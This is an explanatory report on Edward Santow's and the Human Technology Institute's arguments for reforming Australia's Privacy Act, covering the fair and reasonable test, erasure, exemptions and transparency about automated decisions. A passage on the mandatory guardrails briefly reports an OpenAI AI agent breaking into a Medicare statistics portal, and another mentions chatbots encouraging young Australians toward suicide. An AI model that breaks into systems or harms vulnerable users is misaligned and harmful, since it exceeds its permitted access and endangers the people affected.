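# Edward Santow on Privacy Act reform and automated decision-making transparency in Australia

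## Santow, the Privacy Act and his plan for regulating AI

Edward Santow is an Australian lawyer who works on human rights and new technology. He was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and is now Co-Director of the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney, which studies how governments and companies should govern AI. As Commissioner, he led the project that produced the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology* report of May 2021. The report made 38 recommendations, including an AI Safety Commissioner, a duty on government to tell people when it uses AI in decisions about them, and a pause on facial recognition in high-stakes decisions until Parliament passed safeguards. In February 2024 the government appointed him to its temporary AI Expert Group, twelve specialists who advised it on rules for AI in high-risk settings.

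Much of Santow's work at HTI concerns the Privacy Act 1988. He and his colleagues argue that it fails people whose personal information is used in AI systems and automated decisions. They make this argument mostly in submissions to government inquiries, which Santow wrote with others at HTI, such as Sarah Sacher and Nicholas Davis. His colleague Kate Bower made some of HTI's public statements.

### What the Privacy Act covers

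The Privacy Act governs personal information, meaning information or opinion about a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Privacy Reform*, calls the Act Australia's "central, economy-wide framework" for handling it. The core of the Act is a set of thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), in force since 2014. They set out what information a body bound by them, called an APP entity, may collect, what it must tell the person, how it may use and disclose the information, how it must secure it, and when the person can see and correct it. The APPs are principles rather than detailed instructions, and several require "reasonable" steps but leave each body to work out what those are.

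The Privacy Act has broad exemptions for a law described as "economy-wide". It covers federal government agencies and private organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. Most businesses with lower turnover are exempt, and they make up the great majority of Australian businesses, though the Act does cover small firms that provide health services or trade in personal information. Private employers are largely exempt when they handle the records of current and former staff, so a company that uses software to rank its workers from those records may not be bound by the APPs at all. Registered political parties are exempt, and so are media organisations in the course of journalism if they have committed to published privacy standards. State and territory agencies are subject to their own privacy laws, where those exist.

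The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Act. It handles complaints, opens its own investigations, issues guidance and receives notices of serious data breaches. It can make binding findings against an APP entity and, in the worst cases, ask a court to impose a financial penalty.

### Reform since 2023

The present round of reform is based on a review by the Attorney-General's Department, which published its Privacy Act Review Report in February 2023 with 116 proposals. HTI supported the case for reform in a submission the following month. In September 2023 the government agreed to 38 proposals, agreed in principle to 68 and noted the other 10. Agreement in principle meant that ministers accepted the aim but wanted more consultation and an analysis of the costs before committing. They agreed in principle to some of the most ambitious proposals, including ending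 the small-business exemption and introducing a fair and reasonable test, which would require organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably whether or not the person consented.

HTI's worry was delay. On 25 October 2023 it joined more than 25 other organisations in an open letter to the government. According to the Human Technology Institute's *HTI joins with 25 community groups and experts* (2023), the signatories wanted five things:

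- a modern definition of personal information that covers more data
- a fair and reasonable use test
- more money and power for regulators
- a Privacy Act that applies to businesses of every size
- clear rules for technologies that seriously affect human rights, such as facial recognition

Bower, who spoke for HTI on the letter, complained that the government had held the Review Report for more than ten months without producing a draft law.

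Parliament passed the first of two instalments of legislation, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), in November 2024. Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026) notes that the Act gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and required transparency about automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) welcomed the Bill as a "first step" but said much more was needed, according to its *Our recent policy submissions*.

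The rest waited until 31 August 2026, when Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released an exposure draft, a bill that a government publishes for comment before taking it to Parliament. The draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 would enact the fair and reasonable test. Rowland's release, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026), also lists a right to have large digital platforms destroy one's personal information, stricter standards for consent, and a ban on trading in personal information without clear permission. The release does not mention the small-business exemption. Gadens' *Tranche 2 privacy reforms* counts roughly 40 proposals in the whole package, of which 25 strengthen privacy protections and seven aim to make the OAIC more efficient.

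The public had eighteen days to respond, and the Department encouraged submissions of around 1,000 words. Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026) reports that the government intended to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. As of 5 December it appears not to have done so, and the Department describes the draft as subject to further consideration. The fair and reasonable test is not yet law, more than three years after the government accepted it in principle.

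### Where privacy law sits in the plan for AI

Santow's fullest recent account of how these reforms fit with AI regulation came in September 2025, in a submission on behalf of HTI. *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (Davis, Sacher and Santow, 2025) responds to a new interim report on data and digital technology from the Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy.

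They described three courses open to Australia. The first is to rely on existing law and wait to see what harms emerge, an approach they associate with the US federal government under President Trump. The second is to write a detailed statute for AI, as the European Union did with its AI Act. The third, HTI's "third way", is to fix existing laws where AI exposes a weakness and add one flexible statute for high-risk uses.

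Davis and colleagues would begin by looking for gaps in the law, and here they differ from the Productivity Commission mostly on sequence. The Commission wanted a comprehensive analysis before the government imposed any general duties on AI. Davis and colleagues called a review of the entire body of Australian law "Herculean" and unnecessary. They would list the areas where AI poses the greatest risk, check how current law deals with each, and draft the general duties at the same time. By default, they would fill any gaps with technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct whatever tool a person uses. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for instance, covers both a biased manager and a biased ranking program. They would write AI-specific rules only where neutral ones were unlikely to work.

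Earlier inquiries have already found some of the gaps. The three authors wanted the government to act on those immediately, and they named two reforms. One is a legal framework for automated decisions by government, which the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended. Robodebt was the scheme in which officials used a crude automated calculation to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The other is the unfinished reform of the Privacy Act.

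Privacy reform belongs in Santow's plan for regulating AI for practical reasons. Officials, companies and civil society had debated the proposals for years, and some of the ideas were almost two decades old. The Attorney-General's Department counts about 900 written submissions to the process. The reforms are also technology-neutral, so they would bind an AI company and a mailing-list broker in the same way. The argument is weaker where it relies on the government's promises. Davis and colleagues wrote that the government had "committed to implement the majority of the reforms", but it had agreed outright to only 38 of the 116, about a third. Ministers had left themselves room to back out of the reforms that HTI cared about most.

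A stronger Privacy Act would still not cover much of AI, because it applies only when someone handles personal information. The submission's list of harms includes chatbots that encouraged young Australians to take their own lives and a largely automated pro-Russian website that spread propaganda before the 2025 federal election. Neither is mainly a problem of how someone collected or disclosed personal data.

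For that wider area, HTI proposes framework legislation, a statute that sets default definitions and rules for AI across the economy and lets other laws depart from them where there is reason to. It would define risk and set out how to assess it, weighing a system's benefits as well as its dangers and treating AI in policing as riskier than AI in a computer game. Developers and deployers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Under a rebuttable presumption of liability, the person responsible for a decision made with AI would be legally liable for its effects unless that person could show otherwise.

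If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, privacy law covers whether the bank collected and used the applicant's information properly. The framework statute would require the bank to assess and reduce the risk of a wrong or unfair refusal, and would stop it from avoiding responsibility by blaming the software. Amendments to separate laws could cover some of this, but according to the submission, they might define the same concepts differently and leave businesses with overlapping duties.

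Much then depends on the regulators, because "reasonable steps" gives companies less direction than a checklist would. The authors concede that their approach works only with consistent interpretation, early guidance and properly funded agencies, so their plan includes support for regulators in skills, powers and money.

### The "regulation taker" dispute

HTI and the Productivity Commission agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both want AI regulation to be proportionate, based on risk and outcomes, and technology-neutral where possible. The Commission feared that "poorly designed regulation could stifle AI investment without improving outcomes". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to Australia's output over ten years. It argued for relying on existing laws, updated where necessary, and pausing work on mandatory rules in the meantime. It also thought Australia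 should be a "regulation taker", because the choices of larger jurisdictions will shape its regulation anyway.

Davis and colleagues objected that the Commission had quantified the benefits but not the harms. Their own figures do not settle the matter. Scams cost Australians more than A$2 billion in 2024. Losses rose early in 2025, which commentators attributed to AI, and Davis and colleagues infer from that rise an extra cost in the order of A$500 million a year. This comes to A$5 billion over a decade, or about 4 per cent of the Commission's projected gain. Failed government systems are stronger evidence of harm. Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion and ended in A$2.4 billion of payouts. But Robodebt was not AI, as they acknowledge, so it shows what badly governed automation can cost, not how often AI systems fail. Their better argument is that governments cannot simply offset human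 rights violations against projected productivity. This is an objection of principle, so a larger estimate of the gains would not answer it.

The two sides also disagree about certainty for business. The Commission thought that untested rules would reduce it. HTI cited research it had done with the e61 Institute, an economic research body. The research found that firms delay investing in AI when they cannot tell what the law will require, and that a pragmatic, technology-neutral approach serves productivity best. Because of HTI's involvement, and because the research was still unpublished at the time, it elaborates HTI's view more than it independently supports it.

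The reply is more concrete about regulation-taking. Australians once benefited from the "Brussels effect", in which global companies followed European standards everywhere because a single set of practices was cheaper. Australia can no longer count on this, according to the reply, which gives the example of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta confirmed to the Australian Parliament that it let European customers opt out of having their personal data used to train its generative AI models. It had not offered the same choice in Australia, where no law required it. The reply adds that foreign rules don't apply to the many local companies with no overseas business, and that foreign legislators will not have written their rules with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in mind.

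The Meta case is good evidence that a company won't extend foreign legal protections to Australians when it has no reason to. But it is only one company, and the European right comes from data protection law rather than the EU's AI Act, so the case supports reforming the Privacy Act more directly than it supports a new AI statute. A "regulation taker" could also respond by copying the European rule into Australian law. HTI objects to waiting for foreign law to protect Australians, but its submission favours aligning with international approaches as far as possible.

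### What became of the mandatory guardrails

The Productivity Commission wanted to pause the ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had proposed in September 2024. The guardrails included testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and would have bound both developers and deployers. The Department offered three ways to legislate them: amendments to existing laws, framework legislation or a standalone AI Act. HTI chose framework legislation.

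In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. Under the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing processes would also guide the response to a major AI incident.

Ministers partly reversed course in July 2026. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests*. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that month that every relevant agency would pursue AI safety, using existing laws and new powers where needed. A joint ministerial statement from the Attorney-General's Department listed privacy reform among the government's AI safety priorities,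 along with a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety from the start. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Henry Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy and asked whether the plan was coherent, a concern close to HTI's own case for a framework statute.

In September OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its AI agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and mandatory standards. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that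 the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, and that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refused these assessments. These are plans for legislation, and according to an earlier report, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), AI-specific laws were expected to start in 2027.

HTI had warned a year earlier that a passive government would let emergencies set its AI rules. That proved only partly right, because ministers had promised standards before the breach came to light. The breach seems to have changed how strict the standards are and led the government to choose a single regulator over Charlton's many agencies. The new body will also differ from the AI Safety Commissioner in Santow's 2021 report, whose main job was to lend expertise to existing regulators, not to police companies.

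As announced, the new standards apply to frontier AI companies, the makers of the most advanced models, whereas the old guardrails, like HTI's framework statute, would have applied to high-risk uses, however simple the software. A welfare agency with a crude debt calculator would fall outside the November plan. An employer that screens job applicants with a tool built on a frontier model would apparently fall outside it too, since the duties would rest with the model's developer. Existing law, including the Privacy Act, would still govern what the agency and the employer do.

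## Why consent is not enough, and the fair and reasonable test

HTI's case for changing the Privacy Act starts from human rights law. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that Australia ratified in 1980, protects people from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. In HTI's *Submission to the Privacy Act Review Report consultation*, Farthing, Perry and Santow (2023) argued that this right is not absolute, but that respect for privacy is the default and any limit on it needs a justification. They added that privacy underpins other rights, such as freedom of association, religion and expression, because it curbs the misuse of personal data.

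They took their standard of justification from the Siracusa Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984 to explain when a state may restrict the covenant's rights. The state must show that a restriction has a basis in law, is not arbitrary, pursues a legitimate aim, responds to a pressing public or social need, and goes no further than the aim requires. The Principles are influential guidance rather than a treaty, and they are written for states, whereas much of HTI's criticism concerns companies. To cover companies, the argument also needs the UN Human Rights Committee's 1988 reading of Article 17, which requires states to have laws on data held by private bodies too. Australia may therefore breach the covenant if its law lets a company pry into its customers' lives, even though the company itself does not breach it.

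### The trouble with ticked boxes

Santow argues that "tick-a-box consent is rarely genuine", though companies usually rely on consent to justify their use of personal information. In an August 2026 statement from the Human Technology Institute, he said that people often have no choice but to hand over their information if they want an important service, or even to deal with a company or government. Someone who needs a bank account will tick the box whatever the terms are, so her tick is weak evidence of what she thinks of them.

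AI undermines consent even when nobody is under pressure to give it. Software can combine data from many sources and infer things that a person never disclosed, so a customer who reads every word of a privacy policy still cannot know what she is agreeing to. Farthing and colleagues supported better consent rules but thought that informed consent alone could not deal with these risks. They concluded that the organisation handling the information, rather than the individual, should be responsible for making sure that nobody uses it against that person.

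One could accept all of that criticism and still prefer to repair consent rather than reduce its role. In its draft, the government tries to do both. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The department explains in its consultation paper that consent given with one tick for several different uses would probably not be voluntary, and that consent given through a pre-ticked box would probably not be unambiguous.

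An organisation would need this stricter consent to collect sensitive information, such as health records or religious beliefs, or to trade personal information. Both rules have exceptions. The broadest would let an organisation collect sensitive information without consent if it comes from a "publicly available document", which can include a social media post that anyone could see by creating an account. HTI warned in 2023 that generative AI developers train their systems on vast amounts of public material, often without people's knowledge. Under the draft, only the fair and reasonable test would protect people from most of this collection.

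### What the test requires

The test itself is one sentence long. An APP entity must not collect, use or disclose personal information unless doing so is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances" and lawful. To decide what is fair and reasonable, the draft Bill requires the entity to consider:

- whether a reasonable person would expect the handling
- whether it relates to the entity's functions or activities
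- whether the entity is transparent about how and why it handles the information
- whether less information, or information that is not personal, would serve the purpose
- whether the person has a genuine choice
- the effect on the person's privacy and any risk of harm, and whether these are proportionate to the benefits for the person or the entity
- if the person is a child, the child's best interests, as a primary consideration

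No factor is decisive, and an entity does not have to satisfy all of them. The test does not apply where a law or court order requires or authorises the handling of the information, or in listed situations such as a serious threat to someone's life.

HTI had asked for this guidance to appear in the Act or in OAIC guidance rather than only in a bill's explanatory material, and the draft puts the factors in the Act. The form of the rule also suits HTI's argument, since it forbids handling personal information unless the conditions are met. But the draft is more generous to business than the human rights argument HTI bases its support on, because the proportionality factor counts benefits to the company. Under the Siracusa Principles, a restriction has to answer a public or social need, and a retailer's profit margin is hard to describe as one.

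The first factor also has a weakness. People used to surveillance may expect practices they dislike, so a test based on expectations could approve whatever has become common. The Attorney-General's Department tries to prevent this by tying expectations to community standards and by saying that a practice does not become expected merely because a privacy policy describes it. Both points are in the consultation paper but not in the draft Bill.

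The draft also involves a trade-off that Santow's statement did not mention. At present, an organisation generally needs consent to use information for an unexpected or unrelated purpose. The draft would remove that requirement and let the organisation decide for itself whether the new use was fair and reasonable. Consent would no longer permit every use, as Santow said, but people could also prevent fewer uses by refusing it. The Department responds that a use is unlikely to pass the test if it is unrelated to the organisation's activities and people neither expect nor genuinely choose it.

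### A retailer that charges some customers more

Santow gave the example that some retailers use personal data to charge some people more. He named no retailer, but a hypothetical supermarket chain shows what would change. Customers join its loyalty scheme by ticking a box to accept a long privacy policy, which includes a paragraph saying that the chain may use purchase histories to set prices. The chain's software detects that a customer buys the same brand of coffee every week whatever the price, and its website starts quoting her a higher price than it quotes other people.

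Under the present rules, the chain must first show that it collected the purchase history by lawful and fair means and that the history was reasonably necessary for its business. A record of sales to loyalty members probably qualifies. If pricing is a different purpose from the one for which it collected the history, the chain can rely on the consent the customer gave by ticking a box. She could reply that this consent was not valid, since OAIC guidance already says that consent should be voluntary and specific. If the consent is valid, she has little left to argue, because the privacy principles contain no test of whether it is fair to use her loyalty against her.

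Under the test, the chain would have to justify the use itself. Pricing clearly relates to its activities, which counts in its favour, but shoppers expect a loyalty scheme to bring discounts, not higher prices. Disclosing the use deep in a policy provides little transparency, and the shopper has no genuine choice if she must accept the terms or leave the scheme. The harm is financial and the chain is the main beneficiary, which the Department says is unlikely to be proportionate where the risk to people is significant.

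Whether the chain could use less information depends on how it describes its purpose. It could manage stock or cover its costs with anonymous sales figures, but it can't charge individual prices without information about individuals. If a regulator accepted individual pricing as the purpose, this factor would be almost useless.

The scheme would probably fail, though a redesigned version might pass. If the chain told shoppers plainly that their history affected the price, and let them switch this off and pay the ordinary price, the scheme would do better on expectation, transparency and choice. A harder case is a chain that never raises anyone's price but sends coupons only to people who would otherwise shop elsewhere. Loyal customers still pay more than those who get coupons. Most people would call the coupon a discount, and the draft does not address whether the law should treat it differently.

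### Unnamed people and inferred facts

These rules apply only to personal information. The Act requires that the information be about someone who is at least "reasonably identifiable", which leaves room to argue over a person a company can track but not name. An advertising network, for instance, may have only a code for a phone and still follow its owner from one app to the next. Farthing and colleagues wanted the law to treat people as identifiable whenever a company can distinguish them from others in a group, even if nobody knows who they are.

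The draft Bill largely does what HTI wants. A note to the new definition says that a person can be identifiable without a name if the information allows others to recognise them, single them out or deal with them as a distinct individual. It gives pseudonyms, location data and patterns of activity as examples. However, this wording appears only in the note, which describes what "can be the case". The operative section on who is reasonably identifiable refers only to identifying a person by combining information that is reasonably available. Moving the singling-out wording into that section would give HTI a firmer result.

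The draft also replaces information "about" a person with information that "relates to" them. The consultation paper illustrates this with a building inspector who reports storm damage to a property. The findings relate to the building, but if a regulator later investigates the inspector for negligence, they also relate to the inspector. Information can therefore become personal because of the purpose for which someone handles it.

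HTI's other concern is inferences. The draft makes clear that an organisation can "collect" information by deriving it from other data, so an AI system's guess about a person would count as collection. The rule for sensitive inferences is more detailed. In the Department's example, a company that records a customer's order for a halal meal has not collected information about her religious beliefs. If it uses the order to work out her religion and sends her marketing for a religious festival, it has collected that information and needs consent.

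The rule closes one loophole by applying even if the company never writes the inference down, but machine learning may open another. A pricing model can charge members of one ethnic group more because of what they buy and where they live, without ever classifying them by ethnicity. The draft covers personal information if the circumstances indicate that it is used "as sensitive information", and it is unclear whether a correlation within a model would be enough. Farthing and colleagues had asked for guidance with examples of sensitive inferences, and this would be a good one to include.

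### Erasure

In 2023, HTI supported a right to erasure and a right to have search engines remove certain results about a person. It asked for more detail on information that organisations would quarantine rather than destroy, and wanted any rules on third-party access to be in the Act itself. In 2025, Davis and colleagues defended erasure as a way to give people agency over their own data and reputation.

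The Productivity Commission's interim report recommended against the right because the burden on organisations would be high and the benefit to privacy uncertain. This objection is serious because a company may have copied one customer's details into dozens of systems and backups, and few customers may ever ask it to find them all. Davis and colleagues conceded that there might be "some complexities" for business but said that these did not justify dropping the reform. They did not estimate the cost or how many people would use the right, so they left the practical objection unanswered.

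The government's compromise is to give the right only against large digital platforms, meaning online services whose corporate group has worldwide revenue of at least A$500 million a year, or which average at least 2.5 million users a month in Australia. Regulations could add others. A platform would have to destroy a person's information on request, unless the request was vexatious, the law required the platform to keep the information, the platform strictly needed it for a service the person still used, or destruction was technically impossible or infeasible after reasonable steps. The last exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer may be able to delete someone's posts but not remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

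The thresholds address much of the objection about cost, because the companies that meet them can afford to comply. But they also exclude smaller data brokers. People have good reason to want these brokers to erase their information, and may never learn the brokers' names. The brokers would have to consider destroying information they no longer need, but nobody could demand that they destroy it. The draft contains no separate right to have search results removed.

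### Who would stay outside the Act

HTI's positions on exemptions follow most directly from its human rights argument. If every limit on privacy needs its own justification, a law should not excuse a whole class of organisations in advance. Farthing and colleagues saw no reason in principle to exempt a company because it is small, particularly when AI lets a small company affect many people. They thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to justify exempting entire categories such as political parties and journalism, and wanted to replace all the blanket exemptions with narrower limits.

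The argument is strong for political parties, which hold information about voters and have an interest in using it to persuade them. It needs more care with journalism, because freedom of expression is also a right under the covenant, and a reporter investigating a minister cannot ask for the minister's consent or give notice before collecting evidence. A narrower exemption would have to protect that work without making editors defend each story to a regulator, and Farthing and colleagues did not draft one. For small businesses, the difficulty is cost. A café with a mailing list has no compliance staff, and its owner would find a seven-factor test harder to apply than a checklist.

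The draft Bill removes none of these exemptions. It changes only the rule that brings small businesses under the Act if they deal in personal information. Even under the changed rule, a small company that buys a customer list could still be exempt if the people on the list had consented to the collection, and the fair and reasonable test would then not apply to it. If the coffee retailer were an exempt small business, the test would not apply to it either.

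Sarah Sacher of the Human Technology Institute said in August 2026 that it "makes no sense" to let small businesses and employers avoid privacy duties when companies of every size use AI. The institute called on the government to introduce the remaining reforms in its current term.

### Cost, vagueness and the Productivity Commission

Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* describes the draft as a decisive shift that would require organisations to make substantial changes. Businesses already under the Act would have to review old databases as well as new projects, because the test would apply to new uses of information they already hold. They would also be unsure exactly what the law required. Two careful companies could weigh the same seven factors and reach different answers, and the one that got it wrong might find out only when the OAIC investigated. Consent has the practical advantage that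 a company can record it and a lawyer can check the record.

The government replies that the test replaces several complicated rules with one, and that the OAIC will publish guidance with examples. Crompton and Shao (2026) call the draft a "technology-agnostic and principles-based upgrade", and such a rule has to be open-ended to cover products that do not exist yet. Not all of industry opposes the idea, and ADMA, a marketing body, has broadly supported a fair and reasonable requirement (*Regulatory update*). The objection that the test is vague will be strongest in the first few years, before there are many decided cases. During that time, vagueness may also hurt the people the test is meant to protect, because each company makes the first judgement about its own conduct.

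The Productivity Commission agreed with HTI that the Act relies too much on consent, but proposed a different remedy. Its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (August 2025), included outcomes-based privacy regulation as one of four reform areas. Organisations could choose to comply by meeting criteria about results instead of following rules about procedure. The strongest argument for this is that notices and consent forms cost money and protect almost nobody, so a company that treats people well should not have to produce them.

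Davis and colleagues answered that the fair and reasonable test already dealt with the failure of consent, that the Act was already built on flexible principles, and that a second system would bring new costs and uncertainty. The OAIC also warned that an alternative pathway would undermine privacy regulation and leave businesses less certain of their duties. Officials had consulted on the fair and reasonable test for years, but no Australian company had yet worked under it, which weakens the charge that the Commission's plan was "untested".

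HTI's evidence on innovation is also weaker than its conclusion. The Commission had written that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "stifled firm productivity and innovation", and Davis and colleagues replied that there was "little, if any, evidence" for this view. But in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been no loss to privacy, but the finding can't be dismissed. HTI's counterexample was California, which has strong privacy law and many technology companies, but the state's main privacy statute took effect only in 2020, long after Silicon Valley had grown up. HTI also cited research on hidden benefits, such as cleaner data, and a study of start-ups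 which found that data protection law both stimulated and constrained innovation.

Davis and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM report on the cost of weak privacy. It put the average cost of a data breach to an Australian organisation at A$4.03 million, up 32 per cent in five years. It also found that 95 per cent of the organisations studied had suffered more than one breach, but IBM studied organisations that had already had a breach, so this figure does not show how common breaches are in the economy. The cost of breaches is a reason to collect less data and keep it for a shorter time, because a company cannot leak data it does not hold. It has little to do with whether a retailer may use the data it does hold to set prices.

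HTI also cited public opinion. Davis and colleagues referred to OAIC research from 2023 in which 85 per cent of Australians wanted more control and choice over their personal information, 87 per cent thought that trading in it was unfair and unreasonable, and 61 per cent were uncomfortable with businesses using AI and that information to make decisions about them. HTI's August 2026 statement added two undated OAIC figures: 68 per cent felt that they had no genuine choice but to share their information when asked, and 80 per cent wanted limits on its use for AI. HTI gives neither the sample sizes nor the wording of the questions. The wording matters because most people will agree that they want more control if the question mentions no cost, but fewer might agree if it meant paying for a service that is now free.

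The surveys can still be used to rebut the common argument that people must not care about privacy because they keep handing over their data. If two-thirds feel that they have no choice, their behaviour is weak evidence of their preferences. The surveys could also help a regulator judge what a reasonable person expects, but they cannot show that one legal test would protect people better than another.

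The Commission changed its position on the test before the government published its draft. According to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, the final report of December 2025 recommended adding an outcomes-based fair and reasonable test to the Privacy Act and phasing out the existing privacy principles. Dawson and Amir (2026), in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, likewise describe a simple test that would replace the current framework. HTI had won the argument for the test, but not in the form it wanted, which was as part of a longer list of duties and rights.

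The draft Bill falls between the two. It makes the fair and reasonable test the central rule and replaces the three principles that now govern collection, use and disclosure, much as the Commission wanted. It keeps separate principles on notice, marketing, security and access, and adds one on erasure, a right the Commission advised against in its interim report.

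## What people should be told about automated decisions

An organisation's openness about how it handles personal information is one of seven factors in the fair and reasonable test. The test does not specify what the organisation should tell someone when a computer helps decide their case.

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan. The lender's program analyses her bank statements, predicts that she will miss repayments and recommends refusal. An employee then approves the recommendation. Most people would want "transparency" in this case, but the word can mean five things.

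| Form of transparency | What the applicant would learn | What she could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General statement in a privacy policy | The lender uses software to help decide loan applications, and feeds it certain kinds of personal information | Choose another lender before she applies |
| Notice to her | Software played a part in her own refusal | Ask for a person to look again |
| Explanation on request | The program mistook transfers to her sister for gambling | Correct the mistake and reapply |
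| Legal reasons | The rule the decision-maker applied, the facts it found and its evidence | Prepare an appeal, if the law gives her one |
| Public register of systems | The program exists, has a stated purpose and got certain results in testing | Little in her own case, but a journalist or advocate could find a fault that affects thousands |

An organisation can provide one of these and withhold the rest. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) gives the example of the Australian Taxation Office, which sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts it had put on hold. Recipients learned that they owed money, but not how or why the debts had arisen. The office later apologised.

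### The Review Report's proposals

The Review Report made three proposals about automated decisions. Under Proposal 19.1, privacy policies would set out the types of personal information that organisations use in "substantially automated" decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights. Proposal 19.2 would have the Act indicate which types of decision have such an effect. Proposal 19.3 would give people a right to request meaningful information about how an organisation makes these decisions.

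HTI supported all three in 2023 and asked for two additions. Farthing and colleagues wanted the law to make clear that a decision is "substantially automated" if a system produces an inference, prediction or recommendation that a person may use to make the final decision. Otherwise a lender could avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the system's recommendations. They also wanted privacy policies to name the types of decision involved as well as the types of information, because people would struggle to ask how an organisation makes a decision if they don't know that it automates that kind of decision.

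### What the 2024 Act requires

Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024) adds three clauses, APPs 1.7 to 1.9, which start on 10 December 2026. Under APP 1.7, an organisation must put information about automated decisions in its privacy policy if:

- it has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it
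- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that person

Under APP 1.8, the policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decision they make alone, and the kinds they help a person to make. Under APP 1.9, a refusal or failure to decide counts as a decision, and the effect on the person can be good or bad. Its examples are decisions to grant or refuse a benefit under legislation, and decisions about rights under a contract or access to a significant service.

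The duty covers decisions made after the clauses take effect, even if the organisation installed the program or collected the data years earlier. An organisation that leaves the information out of its policy can face a civil penalty.

HTI got most of what it had asked for on privacy policies, which must now name kinds of decision and cover programs that only assist. These requirements almost certainly cover the loan refusal. But the applicant would find only a sentence that applies to every customer, for example that the lender uses software to help assess loan applications, based on income, spending and repayment history. She would not learn from it that the program had recommended refusing her, or how often employees disagree with the program.

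She probably wouldn't read the policy anyway. It may be most useful to regulators and consumer groups, who can compare lenders' policies and ask why one lists a practice that another leaves out.

### When software counts

In January 2025, HTI proposed a different threshold for government decisions. Sacher and Santow would apply safeguards where automation is a "material factor" in a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. They adapted this test from the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 *Human Rights and Technology* report. Santow had led that report, so the Commission's support for the test is not independent of his.

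Automation is clearly material if a system handles all the key elements of a decision, and probably material if it generates a key piece of data that an official relies on. If the software only displays information for the official to consider, its effect is probably trivial.

HTI's 2023 wording and the 2024 Act would both cover the refused loan, as would the 2025 test if it applied to private lenders. But suppose the employee had studied the bank statements herself, decided to refuse, and only then glanced at the program's prediction. HTI's 2023 wording would still cover the decision, because the system had produced a prediction that a person might use. The 2025 test probably would not, because she did not rely on the prediction. Under the Act, it is arguable whether the program's work was "substantially" related to the decision.

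The 2025 test comes closest to measuring how much influence the software had, which is what matters. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because the applicant cannot see how carefully the employee read her file and the lender has a reason to exaggerate that care. The test would also be hard to apply in privacy policies, because a lender has to write its policy before it knows how much its staff will rely on the program in each case. The Act's focus on what the program does is easier to apply in advance.

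The 2025 proposal is also wider because it does not require the program to use personal information, and it covers some government actions that fall short of a decision, such as using a risk profile to open an investigation. Sacher and Santow also mention a tool that scores jobseekers' employability and so determines how much help and monitoring they get.

Businesses could reasonably object that such rules cover ordinary software. The Act refers to a "computer program", not to AI, and almost every important decision now involves one. A policy that listed every spreadsheet would be useless to readers. HTI's exclusion for software that merely displays information and the Act's words "substantially and directly" deal with part of the problem. A spreadsheet that works out whether an applicant's income is high enough would probably still count, and it should, because even simple arithmetic can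 do harm, as it did in Robodebt.

### The missing right to an explanation

The government had committed to the right in Proposal 19.3, but the 2024 Act does not contain it. The 2026 draft Bill does not contain it either, and has no provisions specifically about automated decisions. If Parliament passed the draft unchanged, the woman refused a loan would still have no general right to ask how the lender's program had assessed her.

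She might learn something about the decision by using her existing right to see the information that an organisation holds about her. The program's prediction is information about her, but the lender could refuse access if it would reveal how the lender evaluated her in a commercially sensitive decision-making process. Under the Attorney-General's Department's draft, the lender would generally have to give written reasons for refusing, which "may include an explanation for the commercially sensitive decision", so the lender could choose whether to include one.

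A lender that spent years developing a scoring model should not have to give competitors its formula, and the applicant doesn't need it. Telling her that the program had treated transfers to her sister as gambling would help her a great deal without revealing much that a rival lender could use. Parliament could therefore enact Proposal 19.3 and still protect lenders' trade secrets.

### What HTI asks of government

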